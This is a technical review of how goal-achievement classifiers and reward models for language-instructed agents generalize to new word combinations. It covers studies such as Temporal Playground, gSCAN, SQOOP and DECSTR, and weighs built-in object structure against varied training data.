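In *Grounding Spatio-Temporal Language with Transformers* (2021), Karch and colleagues gave the classifier, which they call a truth function, a record of the entire 30-step episode instead of a single state. Their world, Temporal Playground, has the same 32 object types and three objects per scene, but animals can now move on their own. The language adds the predicate "shake", the past tense and spatial relations, for a total of 2,672 descriptions built from 53 words.

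| Type of meaning | Example | Descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | grasp red cat | 152 |
| Spatial | grasp thing bottom of cat | 156 |
| Temporal | was grasp red chameleon | 648 |
| Spatio-temporal | grasp thing was bottom of table | 1,716 |

A spatial relation compares an object either with one other object ("left of cat") or with all the others ("left most"). Left, right, top and bottom are fixed directions on the map, so they don't depend on viewpoint.

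"Was" is stricter here than in ordinary English. A past-tense description is true only if the event happened earlier and is no longer happening at the end of the episode. "Was grasp red chameleon" therefore means the agent grasped the red chameleon and then let go. "Grasp thing was bottom of table" means the agent is holding something that used to be below a table and no longer is.

A scripted bot generated 56,837 episodes, with at least 50 for every description. Its grasping scripts let go of the object half the time, so that descriptions in both tenses had plenty of examples. An agent learning from scratch would not be guaranteed this coverage. Karch and colleagues suggest using the classifier to reward an agent that sets its own goals, but they did not train a policy with it, so all the results below are F1 scores.

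### What each network merges first

Most of their classifiers are Transformers. A Transformer processes a list of vectors, and in each layer every vector takes in information from the others, weighted by learned relevance. Here the list contains one vector for the body and one for each object at every step, which makes 120, plus one for each word of the sentence. The network has to reduce all this to a single probability. The three designs differ in what they merge first:

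- The unstructured Transformer puts everything in one list and merges it in one go.
- The spatial-first Transformer merges the body, the objects and the sentence into one vector for each time step, then merges the 30 results.
- The temporal-first Transformer merges each object's 30 steps with the sentence into one vector per object, does the same for the body, then merges the four results.

Each design also has a variant that summarizes the sentence in one vector before combining it with other inputs, as IMAGINE's classifier does with its LSTM. In the standard versions, individual words interact directly with the objects' features.

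For comparison, Karch and colleagues trained two LSTM classifiers. One reads all the objects' features as a single list at each step, and the other processes each object separately and combines the results at the end.

### Sentences removed at random

The first test excluded a random 15 per cent of the sentences of each type from training. The unstructured and temporal-first Transformers did very well on the excluded sentences. The table gives average F1 scores for both models and for their variants that summarize the sentence.

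| Type of meaning | F1 on held-out sentences |
|---|---|
| Basic | 1.00 ± 0.003 |
| Spatial | 0.96 ± 0.020 |
| Temporal | 0.96 ± 0.009 |
| Spatio-temporal | 0.89 ± 0.027 |

The spatial-first Transformers did no better than the LSTMs and sometimes did worse. On spatio-temporal sentences they scored 0.75, against 0.80 for the LSTMs. Karch and colleagues suggest that the network loses the objects' identities when it compresses a whole scene into one vector. To judge "was grasp red cat", the network has to track one cat through 30 vectors that each combine it with two other objects. The temporal-first design keeps the cat's history separate until the last stage.

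Merging over time first performed almost as well as imposing no order. This helps with long episodes, where keeping a vector for every object at every step may take too much memory.

As with the random splits discussed earlier, these scores are weak evidence about systematic generalization. "Grasp thing left of …" has 38 possible endings, and removing 15 per cent at random leaves about 32 of them in training. When Karch and colleagues tested the classifiers on known sentences in new episodes, the scores were only slightly higher. The LSTMs showed the largest difference, averaging 0.82 on known sentences and 0.79 on held-out ones. Most of the errors therefore came from the difficulty of judging the episode rather than from unfamiliar wording.

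### Combinations removed on purpose

For the harder test, Karch and colleagues removed five specific combinations of words from a single training set, then tested each combination separately.

| Missing from training | Unstructured and temporal-first Transformers |
|---|---|
| "red cat", "blue door" and "green cactus" | solved |
| "grow" with plants | solved |
| "right of" | large drop |
| "was left of" | large drop |
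| "was grasp" | close to zero, unless the network first summarizes the sentence |

The spatial-first Transformers and the LSTMs struggled even with the first two groups.

The result for plants is better than IMAGINE's, where transfer from growing animals to growing plants was probably only partial on average. The comparison doesn't isolate a cause, because the architecture, the data and the language all changed. One likely reason is that the new language has more ways to describe a growing plant without naming it. For example, "Grow thing left of dog" can stay in the training set and apply to a tree.

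Transfer was reliable for colours and growth, which are properties of a single object. It was much less reliable for the other three groups, which involve relations or the past tense.

"Right of" tests whether the classifier can build a relation from familiar words. Training includes "right" in "right most", and "of" in "left of", "top of" and "bottom of". If the classifier has learned that "left most" and "left of" concern the same direction, it could apply the same pattern to "right most" and "right of". A count from the grammar gives 456 sentences that contain "right of", in the present or past tense, and training includes none of them.

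The "was left of" test removes another 228 sentences from the training set. Since "right of" is also missing, the only past relations between two particular objects in the classifier's training data are "was top of" and "was bottom of". Karch and colleagues removed all five groups together so they didn't have to retrain every network five times, but this probably made some of the tests harder than if they had removed each group separately.

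Scores on these three groups also varied widely between seeds. Karch and colleagues suggest that networks can fit the training sentences with different strategies, which lead to very different answers on new relations and tenses. IMAGINE's scores on held-out goals had a similar spread.

### Summarizing the sentence in one vector

Having the network summarize the sentence first made little difference in the random test, but it had large and opposite effects here. The table shows the resulting changes in F1 score.

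| Missing from training | Unstructured | Spatial-first | Temporal-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| "right of" | −0.14 ± 0.093 | −0.15 ± 0.234 | −0.20 ± 0.061 |
| "was grasp" | +0.71 ± 0.186 | +0.45 ± 0.178 | +0.52 ± 0.183 |

Karch and colleagues think the network needs a separate vector for each word to handle "right of". The vector for "right" can then interact with the objects' horizontal positions, as it learned to do for "right most", whatever word comes next. A network that summarizes the sentence first has to produce a useful summary of a phrase it has never encountered, and the rest of the network has to use that summary correctly. The unstructured and temporal-first networks showed a similar drop for "was left of".

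A network that links words directly to object features has trouble with "was grasp". The classifier's input includes whether the agent is holding an object, and "grasp" is the only predicate the classifier can judge from a single moment. Karch and colleagues suggest that the network learns to match "grasp" directly with objects in the hand, even when "was" precedes it. If the network summarizes the sentence first, "was" can affect the result before the summary is applied to the objects. The training sentences with "was shake" and "was grow" provide examples of how "was" should change the result.

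This explanation also accounts for scores so close to zero. "Was grasp red lion" is true only if the agent has let go of the lion. A network that ignores "was" accepts episodes in which the agent is still holding the lion and rejects those in which it has let go. It gets no true positives, so its F1 is zero. Used as a reward, its output would train the policy to keep holding the lion, which prevents it from achieving the goal.

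Ignoring "was" should cause the same problem for "was left of", but the performance of the networks with separate words didn't collapse there. Karch and colleagues point out that the language has eight spatial relations, several of which appear in the past tense during training. "Grasp" is the only predicate of its kind, so the network has no similar example to learn from.

Karch and colleagues tuned each network separately, which complicates the comparison between keeping the words separate and summarizing the sentence. The best unstructured network had 1.3 million weights with separate words but 14 million with a summary, and its learning rate was ten times lower with the summary. These settings could explain some of the difference. The spatial-first networks allow a cleaner comparison, since both versions used the same learning rate and had about 3 million weights. Their gain on "was grasp"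 was still 0.45, so size can't be the whole explanation. The drop on "right of" is less certain because, for the spatial-first networks, it was smaller than its spread, although Karch and colleagues report it as highly significant. They may have confused the figures for two of the designs.

### A check for shortcuts

A classifier can score well without learning how the words in a description fit together. If most negative examples involve neither the right object nor the right action, it only has to detect whether one of them is present. Karch and colleagues therefore retested the trained networks on harder negatives, episodes that contained either the object or the action from the description. Scores fell by less than 5 per cent in all five groups.

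This is good evidence against the simplest shortcut, especially for colours and plants, where the scores started high. It is less informative for "was grasp", because a score near zero can hardly fall. The harder negatives, as described, also don't target relations or tense. A stricter test of "right of" would use an episode with the same objects and action but with the positions swapped. A stricter test of "was grasp" would use an episode in which the agent never lets go.

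### Known relations with new objects, and new relations

The object-pair classifier applied familiar relations to new reference objects, while Temporal Playground removed a whole relation. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2021) tested both in one experiment in *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN* and found a similar contrast. They trained a Transformer to follow commands in a six-by-six grid, such as walking to "a blue square north of a red circle". They added decoys, such as a second blue square in the wrong place, so that the network had to use the relation to find the target. The score is the percentage of commands for which the network produced exactly the right sequence of actions.

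In the standard network, words and objects exchange information through attention. Qiu and colleagues also tried removing this exchange.

| Missing from training | With word-object attention | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular (random split) | 95% | 93% |
| Green squares paired with blue circles | 95% | 93% |
| Red squares, as target or reference | 64% | 47% |
| Yellow squares as targets | 50% | 11% |
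| Targets north of the reference | 59% | 86% |
| Targets south-west of the reference | 50% | 87% |

Examples with new pairs of objects were no harder than those in a random split. New directions were much harder for the standard network, even though it had trained on north-west and north-east before being tested on "north", and on south and west before being tested on "south-west". The network without word-object attention did far better on new directions, but worse on new colours and shapes. Qiu and colleagues suspect that the standard network overfits some aspects of the training data.

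This seems to conflict with the results in Temporal Playground, where letting words interact directly with objects helped with "right of". The tasks and networks differ in many ways, and Qiu and colleagues measured actions rather than yes-or-no judgements. The two studies suggest that no single way of combining words with objects is best for every kind of new combination.

There is more evidence that a known relation can transfer to new objects. Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa (2026), in *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models*, trained small Transformers from scratch to match images with captions. Each image is a row of ten pixels containing one or two objects. In a typical setup, the network sees 20 kinds of object on their own but only 15 of them in pairs, with captions such as "3 is on the left of 7". The test uses pairs made from the other five. When training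 included enough kinds of object, the networks matched most of the new pairs to the right captions.

Yamamoto and colleagues also found that some parts of the image network attended more to whichever object was further to the right. When they removed the effect of position on attention, accuracy on new pairs fell to about 50 per cent. The network could still identify the two objects but not which was on the left. The relation transfers because a rule based on position alone works for any object.

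The first experiments used only "left of". When Yamamoto and colleagues added captions with "right of", a one-layer text network could no longer match both correct descriptions to an image, and they had to add a second layer. They never held out "right of" itself, so the experiment doesn't test whether a network can work out a new relation from familiar words.

Recent results with robots are mixed even for known relations. *Spa-Bench* (2026) found that policies on real robots did worse when an instruction paired a familiar object with a familiar spatial concept in a new way, though they could often grasp and move the same objects. In *BURGER* (2026), by contrast, robots that had learned to draw one thing to the left of, under or over another could do the same with pairs of objects that were not in their training. Both studies tested policies, so they give only indirect evidence about classifiers.

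### DECSTR: generating a goal instead of judging a state

The classifiers above check whether a description fits what happened. In *Grounding Language to Autonomously-Acquired Skills via Goal Generation* (Akakzia, Colas and colleagues, 2020), the agent, DECSTR, instead uses the description to generate a precise goal, then checks with a fixed rule whether that goal has been reached.

DECSTR controls a simulated robot arm and three coloured blocks. Its designers built in two relations, "close" and "above". "Close" applies to three pairs of blocks and "above" to six, because order matters for "above". Each arrangement of the blocks therefore becomes a list of nine yes-or-no values. Of the 512 possible lists, 35 describe arrangements that can physically exist, including pyramids and stacks of three.

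The agent first learns to reach these arrangements without any language, rewarding itself when the current list matches its goal exactly. Then a program playing the social partner describes one change in each episode with a sentence such as "get red above green". This produces 5,000 examples, each with a starting arrangement, a sentence and a final arrangement. Akakzia and colleagues used these examples to train a generator that takes a starting arrangement and a sentence and proposes matching final arrangements.

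The generator is a conditional variational autoencoder. During training, one network compresses the final arrangement into a short code, and another reconstructs it from the code, the starting arrangement and the sentence. To generate a goal, the agent gives the second network a random code instead. Different codes give different goals for the same sentence, so if the agent fails to reach one arrangement, it can try another.

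When the generator makes a mistake, the agent rewards itself for reaching the wrong arrangement, much as it would after a false positive from a classifier. Precision measures how often a generated goal fits the sentence, and recall measures the share of all suitable arrangements that the generator finds in 100 tries. Low recall does less harm than low precision because the agent needs only one suitable goal at a time.

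Akakzia and colleagues ran five tests and compared DECSTR with a version whose goals were the blocks' target coordinates instead of the nine values.

| What is new in the test | Size of the test | Precision | Recall | Precision with coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only some of the final arrangements | the training pairs | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.66 |
| The pairing of a known start with a known sentence | 2 pairs | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.78 |
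| The starting arrangement | 29 pairs | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.39 |
| The sentence | 20 pairs | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.0 |
| Both the start and the sentence | 2 pairs | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.0 |

In the first test, each pair of a starting arrangement and a sentence had about 17 suitable final arrangements on average. The training data contained only three or four of these, and the generator found most of the others.

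The scores for new sentences are the most relevant here, but the test is easier than it sounds. The two held-out sentences are "put green on_top_of red" and "put blue far_from red", and the training data includes other sentences with the same meanings, such as "put green above red" and "get blue far_from red". "On_top_of" and "far_from" also appear in training with other blocks. The generator has to interpret a new wording, but it only has to produce changes it has already learned from other sentences. This is much easier than inferring "right of" when no training sentence expresses that relation.

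The coordinate version failed completely on the same two sentences, so the built-in relations helped. With them, the generator only has to learn which of nine values a sentence changes and which combinations are possible, whereas with coordinates it also has to learn what "above" means from the examples. The tests don't show whether it could have learned this with more training data.

Akakzia and colleagues also trained an agent that mapped sentences directly to actions, using a perfect reward function in place of a learned classifier. It followed 76 per cent of instructions, while DECSTR followed 89 per cent on its first attempt and 99 per cent within five attempts. The agent trained directly from language could always move blocks closer together or further apart, but it consistently failed to stack them, even with perfect rewards.

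*Learning Object-Centered Autotelic Behaviors with Graph Neural Networks* (2022) followed up by comparing four policy architectures for reaching goals like DECSTR's. The tests, which involved no language, held out new combinations of structures, relations among three blocks, and taller stacks. Relation networks, which compare objects in pairs, transferred to taller stacks better than two more elaborate graph networks.

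DECSTR can also combine instructions in ways that an OR over objects cannot. It treats each sentence as a set of arrangements that satisfy it, so "and" keeps the arrangements two sets share, "or" joins the sets, and "not" selects all known arrangements outside a set. On 500 random combinations, it succeeded 74 per cent of the time on the first attempt and 94 per cent within five.

However, the designers have to choose the relations in advance and define them correctly. Akakzia and colleagues describe "above" as a comparison of the two blocks' heights. Taken literally, that definition would also count a block that the robot is holding in the air. Learned reward models can make a similar mistake. In an example from *RoboReward* (2026), Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave a robot the maximum score for putting a toy monkey on a towel while the robot was still holding the toy above the towel.

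DECSTR cannot pursue a relation that its nine values don't cover, such as "left of", whatever sentence it is given. The values also describe only the current arrangement, so the agent cannot represent a goal like "was grasp", which depends on a past event.

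## Does transfer need built-in object structure, or will varied training data do?

Engineers supplied both DECSTR's relations and Playground's separate feature list for each object. Some researchers think that networks need such built-in structure to handle new combinations reliably, because ordinary training can produce a network that relies on any shortcut that fits the data. Others think that a generic network will learn to recombine familiar concepts if its training data is varied enough, and that built-in structure only suits the goals its designers had in mind. The experiments suggest that structure reduces the variety of data a network needs, and that enough variety makes up for missing structure on many tests, but not all.

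### A network laid out like the question

*Systematic Generalization* (Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues, 2018) introduced SQOOP, a test whose task is close to that of a goal-achievement classifier. A network receives an image of five scattered letters or digits and answers a yes-or-no question about it, such as whether an A is to the left of a B. The 36 characters and four relations give 5,040 possible questions.

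In the hardest version, each character appears as the first object with only one partner, so the network trains on 144 questions and is tested on the other 4,896. In easier versions, each character has 2, 4, 8 or 18 partners. The training set always contains a million examples, so only their variety changes. Both characters in the question are always in the image, along with others that would make a similar question true, so the network can't answer just by checking which characters are present.

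The most successful design connects three small networks, or modules, in a tree. The first receives the image and the first character's name, the second receives the image and the second character's name, and the third receives their outputs and the relation word. This lets the third module learn what "left of" means from positions alone, whichever characters are involved. The tree made almost no errors, even in the hardest version.

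Generic networks did much worse. FiLM and MAC each made errors on less than 1 per cent of questions when training covered every question, but in the hardest version their error rates were 34.7 and 13.7 per cent. FiLM's failure is relevant to IMAGINE because FiLM uses a similar gate. An LSTM summarizes the question, and the network multiplies image features by numbers computed from that summary (FiLM also adds a second set of numbers). Such a gate is evidently not enough for systematic generalization.

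Dividing a network into modules is not enough either. When the researchers connected the same three modules in a chain, the network did barely better than guessing on new questions, even with 18 partners per character. It easily learned all the questions when they were in its training set.

The tree's success depends on someone knowing the right layout in advance. Bahdanau and colleagues tried to let training choose between the tree and the chain, but the outcome depended heavily on the tree's initial probability. Starting at 10 per cent led to error rates between 32 and 48 per cent in the hardest version, depending on the type of module, while starting at 90 per cent led to error rates below 1 per cent. In another experiment, they kept the tree but let training decide which words went to which module.

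| Network | Errors with 1 partner | With 2 partners | With 18 partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, words assigned by hand | close to 0% | close to 0% | close to 0% |
| Tree, word assignment learned | 27.2% | 2.8% | 0.2% |
| MAC | 13.7% | 9.2% | 0.5% |

With two partners instead of one, nine out of ten runs of the learned tree were almost perfect. This small increase in variety replaced knowledge the designers would otherwise have had to supply. With 18 partners, even MAC needed little of that knowledge.

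*How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?* (2021) found a similar trade-off when the number of characters in each image varied. With five characters per image, module networks generalized almost perfectly whether or not they had separate modules for separate sub-tasks. Networks with separate modules did significantly better when each image had only two characters, where fewer characters appear together and the data is more biased.

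### What AGILE does and does not prove

SQOOP helps in interpreting AGILE, which tested held-out instructions using a reward model whose network was laid out according to each instruction's grammar. A generic model without that layout reached 97.5 per cent, but only on the instructions it had trained on. AGILE therefore shows that a structured reward model can transfer to new instructions, but not that the structure was necessary, because it didn't test the generic model on held-out instructions.

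The 97.5 per cent is a poor guide to how that test would have gone, because MAC and FiLM also mastered the questions they trained on and then made many errors on new ones. However, AGILE trained on a random 90 per cent of its instructions, and MAC made few errors on SQOOP after training on only about half of the possible pairs. A generic reward model might well have passed AGILE's test, so the test would have been weak evidence for structure even if both versions had taken it.

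### A condition that guarantees transfer

*Compositional Generalization from First Principles* (Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues, 2023) looks for conditions under which a model must handle new combinations correctly. Its example is a network that draws two simple shapes, given each one's position, shape, size and colour. In one training set, one of the two shapes always had the same standard appearance while the other varied freely. The test combined any two shapes.

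The measure of the drawings' accuracy was R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the average. An ordinary network scored 0.95 on combinations like those in training but −0.50 over all combinations. A network that drew the two shapes separately and overlaid them scored 0.96 and 0.95, respectively. But when the training set was a random sample of all combinations, the ordinary network scored 0.93 on both measures. The ordinary network needed built-in structure only when training left out most of the combinations.

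The theorem concerns functions of the form

f(z) = C(φ₁(z₁), …, φ_K(z_K))

Each φ_k processes one component of the input, such as one shape, and C combines the results. The learned function must use the same C as the correct one, but it can learn its own φs. If it matches the correct function on the training distribution, it also matches it on every new combination, provided that four conditions hold:

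- C and all the φs are differentiable, and C changes at a limited rate.
- Every value of each component that occurs in the test also occurs somewhere in training.
- The training examples reveal the full effect of each component. For every value of z_k, there must be a finite set of training examples with that value for which rank Σ ∂C/∂φ_k = M, where M is the number of values that φ_k outputs. The training inputs must also fill a continuous region.
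- The learned φs agree with the correct ones at one or more training points.

The rank condition deals with cases where one component hides another. If one shape always covers part of another, no training image shows the covered part. The condition holds if every pixel of each shape is visible in at least one training image.

How IMAGINE's classifier measures up depends on what counts as a component. The following comparison is an inference from the two sets of equations.

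| Condition | Components are the objects in a scene | Components are the words of a goal |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier combines components by the correct rule | yes, an OR over objects | no, the LSTM and a learned network combine the words |
| Each component occurs in training | yes | yes for 56 held-out goals, no for the 8 with "flower" |
| Training reveals each component's effect | yes, in scenes where no other object meets the goal | largely, for example "tree" in "grasp green tree" |
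| Inputs and functions are continuous | no, object types are discrete | no, words are discrete |

The theorem doesn't strictly apply in either case, because a feature list marks each object as one of 32 types, with nothing in between. Still, the classifier nearly meets the conditions for new combinations of objects, which fits its near-perfect scores on known goals in new episodes.

For new combinations of words, the main obstacle is the architecture. The correct rule for "grow green tree" is to check growth, colour and type separately, then require all three for the same object. IMAGINE's classifier can learn this rule, but its architecture doesn't guarantee that it will. This is consistent with the large differences between training runs on held-out goals. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a classifier that doesn't meet them may still generalize, as some runs apparently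 did.

A classifier with a separate check for each word and a fixed rule for combining the checks would come closer to guaranteeing transfer. To transfer "grow" from lions to trees, its growth check would also have to ignore the object's type. The designers would then be supplying both the grammar and the features that each kind of word refers to, leaving the classifier much less to learn.

### The case for varied experience

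Hill and colleagues used a simple agent to test whether such structure is necessary. The agent has a small image network to process pixels, one LSTM to process the instruction, and another for memory. It has no built-in notion of an object and no modules for particular words. In a simulated three-dimensional room, it lifted objects with near-perfect accuracy, although it had only learned to find those objects. In a related test, it put objects on a bed or a tray with over 90 per cent accuracy, although it had previously only lifted them.

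The same agent failed to generalize negation until its training became more varied. It learned to follow instructions such as "find a box" for every object, but it learned negated instructions, such as to find something that is not a box, for only some objects. It was then tested on negated instructions for the remaining objects, in a room with two objects to choose from.

| Objects negated in training | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on the remaining objects |
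|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 40 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.78 |

With six objects, the agent did worse than chance. Hill and colleagues suspect that it learned "not a box" as a name for the other objects in the negation training, rather than learning what "not" means in general. With 100 objects, learning the general meaning was evidently easier than learning a separate list of objects for each phrase. But an accuracy of 0.78 is far from reliable, especially for a reward.

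The agent's viewpoint also mattered. Hill and colleagues built a simple version of the putting task in a grid seen from above, where accuracy on new combinations was 0.40. When they centred the view on the agent and let it see only nearby squares, accuracy rose to 0.60, almost the same as the 0.63 in a matching three-dimensional room. They think a moving viewpoint helps because the agent always occupies the same place in its own view, so it can reuse what it has learned wherever it is.

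In another comparison, they trained almost the same network in two ways and tested whether it could pick the object that matched a new combination of colour and shape. It was always right when trained as an agent that could move around and look at the objects, but right 80 per cent of the time when trained as a classifier that saw only the first image of each episode. IMAGINE's classifier also judges single states, but it probably has less to gain from extra viewpoints because its input already gives each object's exact type and colour.

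*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) separated the variety of training data from its quantity by controlling how many values each visual concept could take and how many combinations of them appeared in training. Accuracy on unseen combinations was 27 to 95 per cent lower than on familiar ones, and adding more examples of the same combinations did not close the gap. Networks improved when training included more combinations, or more values with the total number of examples held fixed. The SQOOP experiments, which kept training sets at a million examples, also showed that variety helps.

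On this view, Playground gives a classifier little help in separating verbs from nouns. Only two of its verbs take an object, and each plant's name appears with just one of them in training. Temporal Playground has another verb and many more sentences, and even the unstructured Transformer learned to apply "grow" to plants there. But that Transformer received a separate vector for each object, so the result doesn't show that variety would be enough without any object structure.

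*Improving Systematic Generalization Through Modularity and Augmentation* (2022) gives evidence that varied training data alone is not enough. The study added up to 150 invented adverbs to a set of commands that originally contained four. A generic network still failed to apply adverbs systematically. A network divided into modules for different parts of the task benefited from the extra examples, but only on tests that closely resembled them.

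Two newer approaches are meant to provide structure without a network designed for one task, though both were tested only on language. *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) trained a model on many randomly generated grammars. Given the specification of SCAN's grammar, the model solved 99.6 per cent of SCAN's commands without having trained on them. Transformers trained directly on SCAN failed on longer commands and new sentence templates. *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026) changes the training objective. It measures how closely a Transformer's internal representations follow the way phrases are built from their parts, and rewarding a closer match during training improved generalization.

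### Which gSCAN tests generic networks learned to pass

Qiu and colleagues based their tests of spatial relations on gSCAN, a benchmark that scores simpler grid commands in the same way. Its results show how the dispute developed over several years. *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* (2020) introduced gSCAN with a set of tests, each of which leaves something different out of the training data. Simple neural networks failed most of them, and researchers responded with specialised designs. In 2021, Qiu and colleagues' general-purpose Transformer passed four of the seven tests below.

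| What is new in the test | Baseline, 2020 | Generic Transformer, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| The phrase "yellow square" | 55% | 99.9% |
| Red squares as targets | 24% | 99.3% |
| Circles of size 2 called "small" | 35% | 99.0% |
| Pushing a square of size 3, which takes twice as many pushes | 93% | 100% |
| Targets to the south-west of the agent | 0% | 0% |
| The adverb "cautiously", after one example | 0% | 0% |
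| "Pull" combined with "while spinning" | 23% | 22% |

The tests with coloured squares are easier than they look. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2021) found in *ReaSCAN* that only about 63 per cent of the tests' examples require both the colour and the shape. In the rest, the scene contains only one object of the right colour or only one of the right shape, so a network could find the target from colour or shape alone. But a network that never combined them would fail many of the examples that require both, so this doesn't account for a score of 99 per cent.

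The failures are less worrying for a goal-achievement classifier than they appear. In the two adverb tests, the Transformer's agent usually reached the right object (98 per cent for "cautiously" and 88 per cent for "while spinning") but moved in the wrong way. When the target was to the south-west, the agent often reached the correct row or column but never the correct square. Visualizations by Qiu and colleagues suggest that the network often located the target but couldn't produce the unfamiliar sequence of turns. This difficulty would mostly affect the policy, because a classifier only has to judge the result. The classifier would still need a record of the whole episode to judge whether an agent moved cautiously.

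*Recursive Decoding* (Setzler, Howland and Phillips, 2022) later made progress on two of the three failed tests by having the network choose one action at a time and receive the updated grid before choosing the next. Once an agent heading for a south-western target has walked far enough south, the target lies due west, which is a familiar situation. Choosing actions this way, together with random starting orientations, raised the score for south-western targets to 44 per cent. On simple walking commands, the agent reached the target 86 per cent of the time, often by a route the benchmark does not count as correct. More varied data alone did not produce this improvement. The original network scored only 0.3 per cent when it was trained on all the same intermediate grids but planned the whole route at once.

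Spilsbury, Marttinen and Ilin (2023), in *Generating Demonstrations for In-Context Compositional Generalization in Grounded Language Learning*, improved the result for "pull while spinning". One of their networks generates similar commands for the same scene, such as pushing the same object while spinning, and another predicts the actions for them. A third network uses these as worked examples for the original command. This method scored 80 per cent, compared with 56 for the best general method that searched the training data for examples. But their method scored only 3 per cent on south-western targets and 0 on "cautiously". These figures, from a 2024 revision, describe networks trained only on gSCAN, not the large pretrained models of 2026.

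Generic networks can also generalize to new relations, at least when training includes closely related ones such as north-west and north-east. The modified Transformer in *When Can Transformers Ground and Compose* (Sikarwar, Patel and Goyal, 2022) scored 99.5 per cent on targets north of another object and 96.5 per cent on targets south-west of one, where the Transformer by Qiu and colleagues had done poorly. It had no module for "north" or any other relation. It gave each grid square its own vector, which included the square's row and column, and it let the words exchange information among themselves, and the squares among themselves, between the layers that connect words to squares.

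Wu and colleagues designed ReaSCAN as a harder successor to gSCAN. Its commands contain clauses about other objects, as in "the blue circle that is in the same row as the small green square". The modified Transformer averaged 82 per cent on its seven tests of new combinations. When Sikarwar and colleagues told the network where the target was, it scored 99.9 per cent on every test, so almost all its errors came from misidentifying the object. Identifying the object is much closer to a classifier's job than what models failed to do on gSCAN.

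The lowest score, 27 per cent, came from commands with one relative clause inside another. Sikarwar and colleagues argue that this test is unfair because it replaces "and" with "that is" between the last two clauses, but nothing in training shows that the two have different meanings there. After they changed the training data to make the difference clear, Transformers could handle more deeply nested clauses. *NeSyCoCo* (2024) combines neural networks with symbolic rules and reports better results than earlier non-symbolic methods on the tests of new co-occurrences and more complex clauses. Explicit structure therefore still had an advantage on the harder language.

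Generic networks also needed a lot of data for a very small language. The Transformer by Qiu and colleagues got worse on most gSCAN tests when it trained on less than about 40 per cent of the 360,000 examples. After the researchers removed one noun, one colour and one adverb, it needed over 80 per cent of the remaining data. This doesn't isolate the effect of variety, because removing the words also reduced the number of examples. But an autotelic agent learns from whatever its partner describes, and it can't count on seeing many examples of every combination early in training.

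### What hand-coded features contribute

The input format helped the "generic" networks that succeeded on gSCAN. They receive a grid in which each square has separate entries for the colour, shape and size of the object there, much like Playground's feature lists. The networks have to learn which features a sentence refers to, but they don't have to learn that objects have colours and shapes.

An accidental flaw in ReaSCAN's design shows how much it can matter to keep objects separate in the input. When an object sits in the top left corner of a box, the original code adds the features of the object and the box together, so no network can recover which colour or size belongs to which. When Sikarwar and colleagues gave boxes their own colour and size entries and left the rest of the network unchanged, the score on new combinations of "same size as" and "inside of" rose from 73 to 86 per cent.

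*When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (2024) offers a partial explanation. It develops a theory for kernel models, whose predictions for a new input depend on its similarity to training inputs, and then tests the theory on deep networks. If an input is made up of distinct parts, a network with random weights preserves that structure in its output. A classifier that receives Playground's features therefore has useful structure before it has learned anything. In the theory, the statistics of the training data also influence how a model uses this structure, so good features alone don't determine how it will generalize.

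Relation networks may show the same dependence on features. They transferred well to taller stacks in the tests that followed DECSTR, where their input was a list of the actual blocks. In SQOOP, they compared pairs of positions in a processed image and couldn't learn to answer all the questions even in the easiest version. The tasks differ in other ways too, but comparing objects in pairs is much easier when the input already separates them.

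Learning such features from pixels is possible in principle. *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (2023) studies networks that compress an image into a separate code for each object, then redraw the image from those codes. It proves that a network will draw new combinations of objects correctly if it has correctly separated the objects in its training images, and if it redraws each object independently and adds the results. This theorem covers only the step from codes to image. A goal-achievement classifier also needs the step from image to codes to be correct for scenes unlike those in training.

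Evidence from practice is less encouraging. Wiedemer and colleagues wrote in 2023 that there was little sign so far that methods for learning separate objects or attributes generalize substantially better. On CLEVR-CoGenT, which tests new pairings of colour and shape in rendered images, the best design in the 2021 study of module networks answered 77 per cent of questions correctly. The 2025 study of data scaling also found that features from DINO and CLIP, two image networks pretrained on large picture collections, supported new combinations only imperfectly. Hill and colleagues' agent learned to recombine colours and shapes from pixels, but it could move around the objects and never had to report whether a goal had been met.

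## Do reward models built on pretrained models judge new goals better?

IMAGINE's classifier failed on "flower" because no training example had adjusted the weights for that word. A pretrained model has already learned from large collections of text, or of images with text, where "flower" occurs in many sentences alongside "rose", "garden" and "plant". It therefore has a useful representation of "flower" before researchers train it to judge goals, even if none of their examples contain the word.

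Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, built a reward model for robots on two pretrained networks. One turns the instruction into 384 numbers, and the other encodes each video frame. They keep both fixed and train only a small Transformer that turns the networks' outputs into a reward. Sentences with similar meanings should produce similar numbers, so what the model learns about "close the door" can carry over to "shut the door", even if "shut" never occurs in the reward model's training data.

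Pretraining also makes it harder to tell which goals are new. In Playground, the classifier was trained only on sentences the partner had uttered, whereas a pretrained model may have processed "green tree" thousands of times. Researchers can leave a combination out of their own training examples, but they usually can't check whether it occurred in the pretraining data, so a correct judgement could come from familiarity rather than systematic generalization. This matters little to someone who only wants a reliable reward for ordinary goals, but it matters more for unusual imagined goals or when a word has a special local meaning, as "grow" does in Playground, where a lion grows as soon as it gets water.

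Tests on unseen instructions predate the current robot reward models. *RoboJev* (2026), a success detector, cites SuccessVQA as earlier work that treated success detection as answering a question about what a robot had done. SuccessVQA measured how well the answers generalized to new instructions and environments.

### What "unseen" means in robot tests

Zhang and colleagues count a task as unseen if it needs a new sequence of actions, looks different or comes with a new instruction. *RoboReward* uses a narrower rule, that no task description appears in both the training and test data. This excludes repeated sentences but not close paraphrases. A test description could also contain a new word or combine familiar words in a new way, and the benchmark's main results don't separate these cases.

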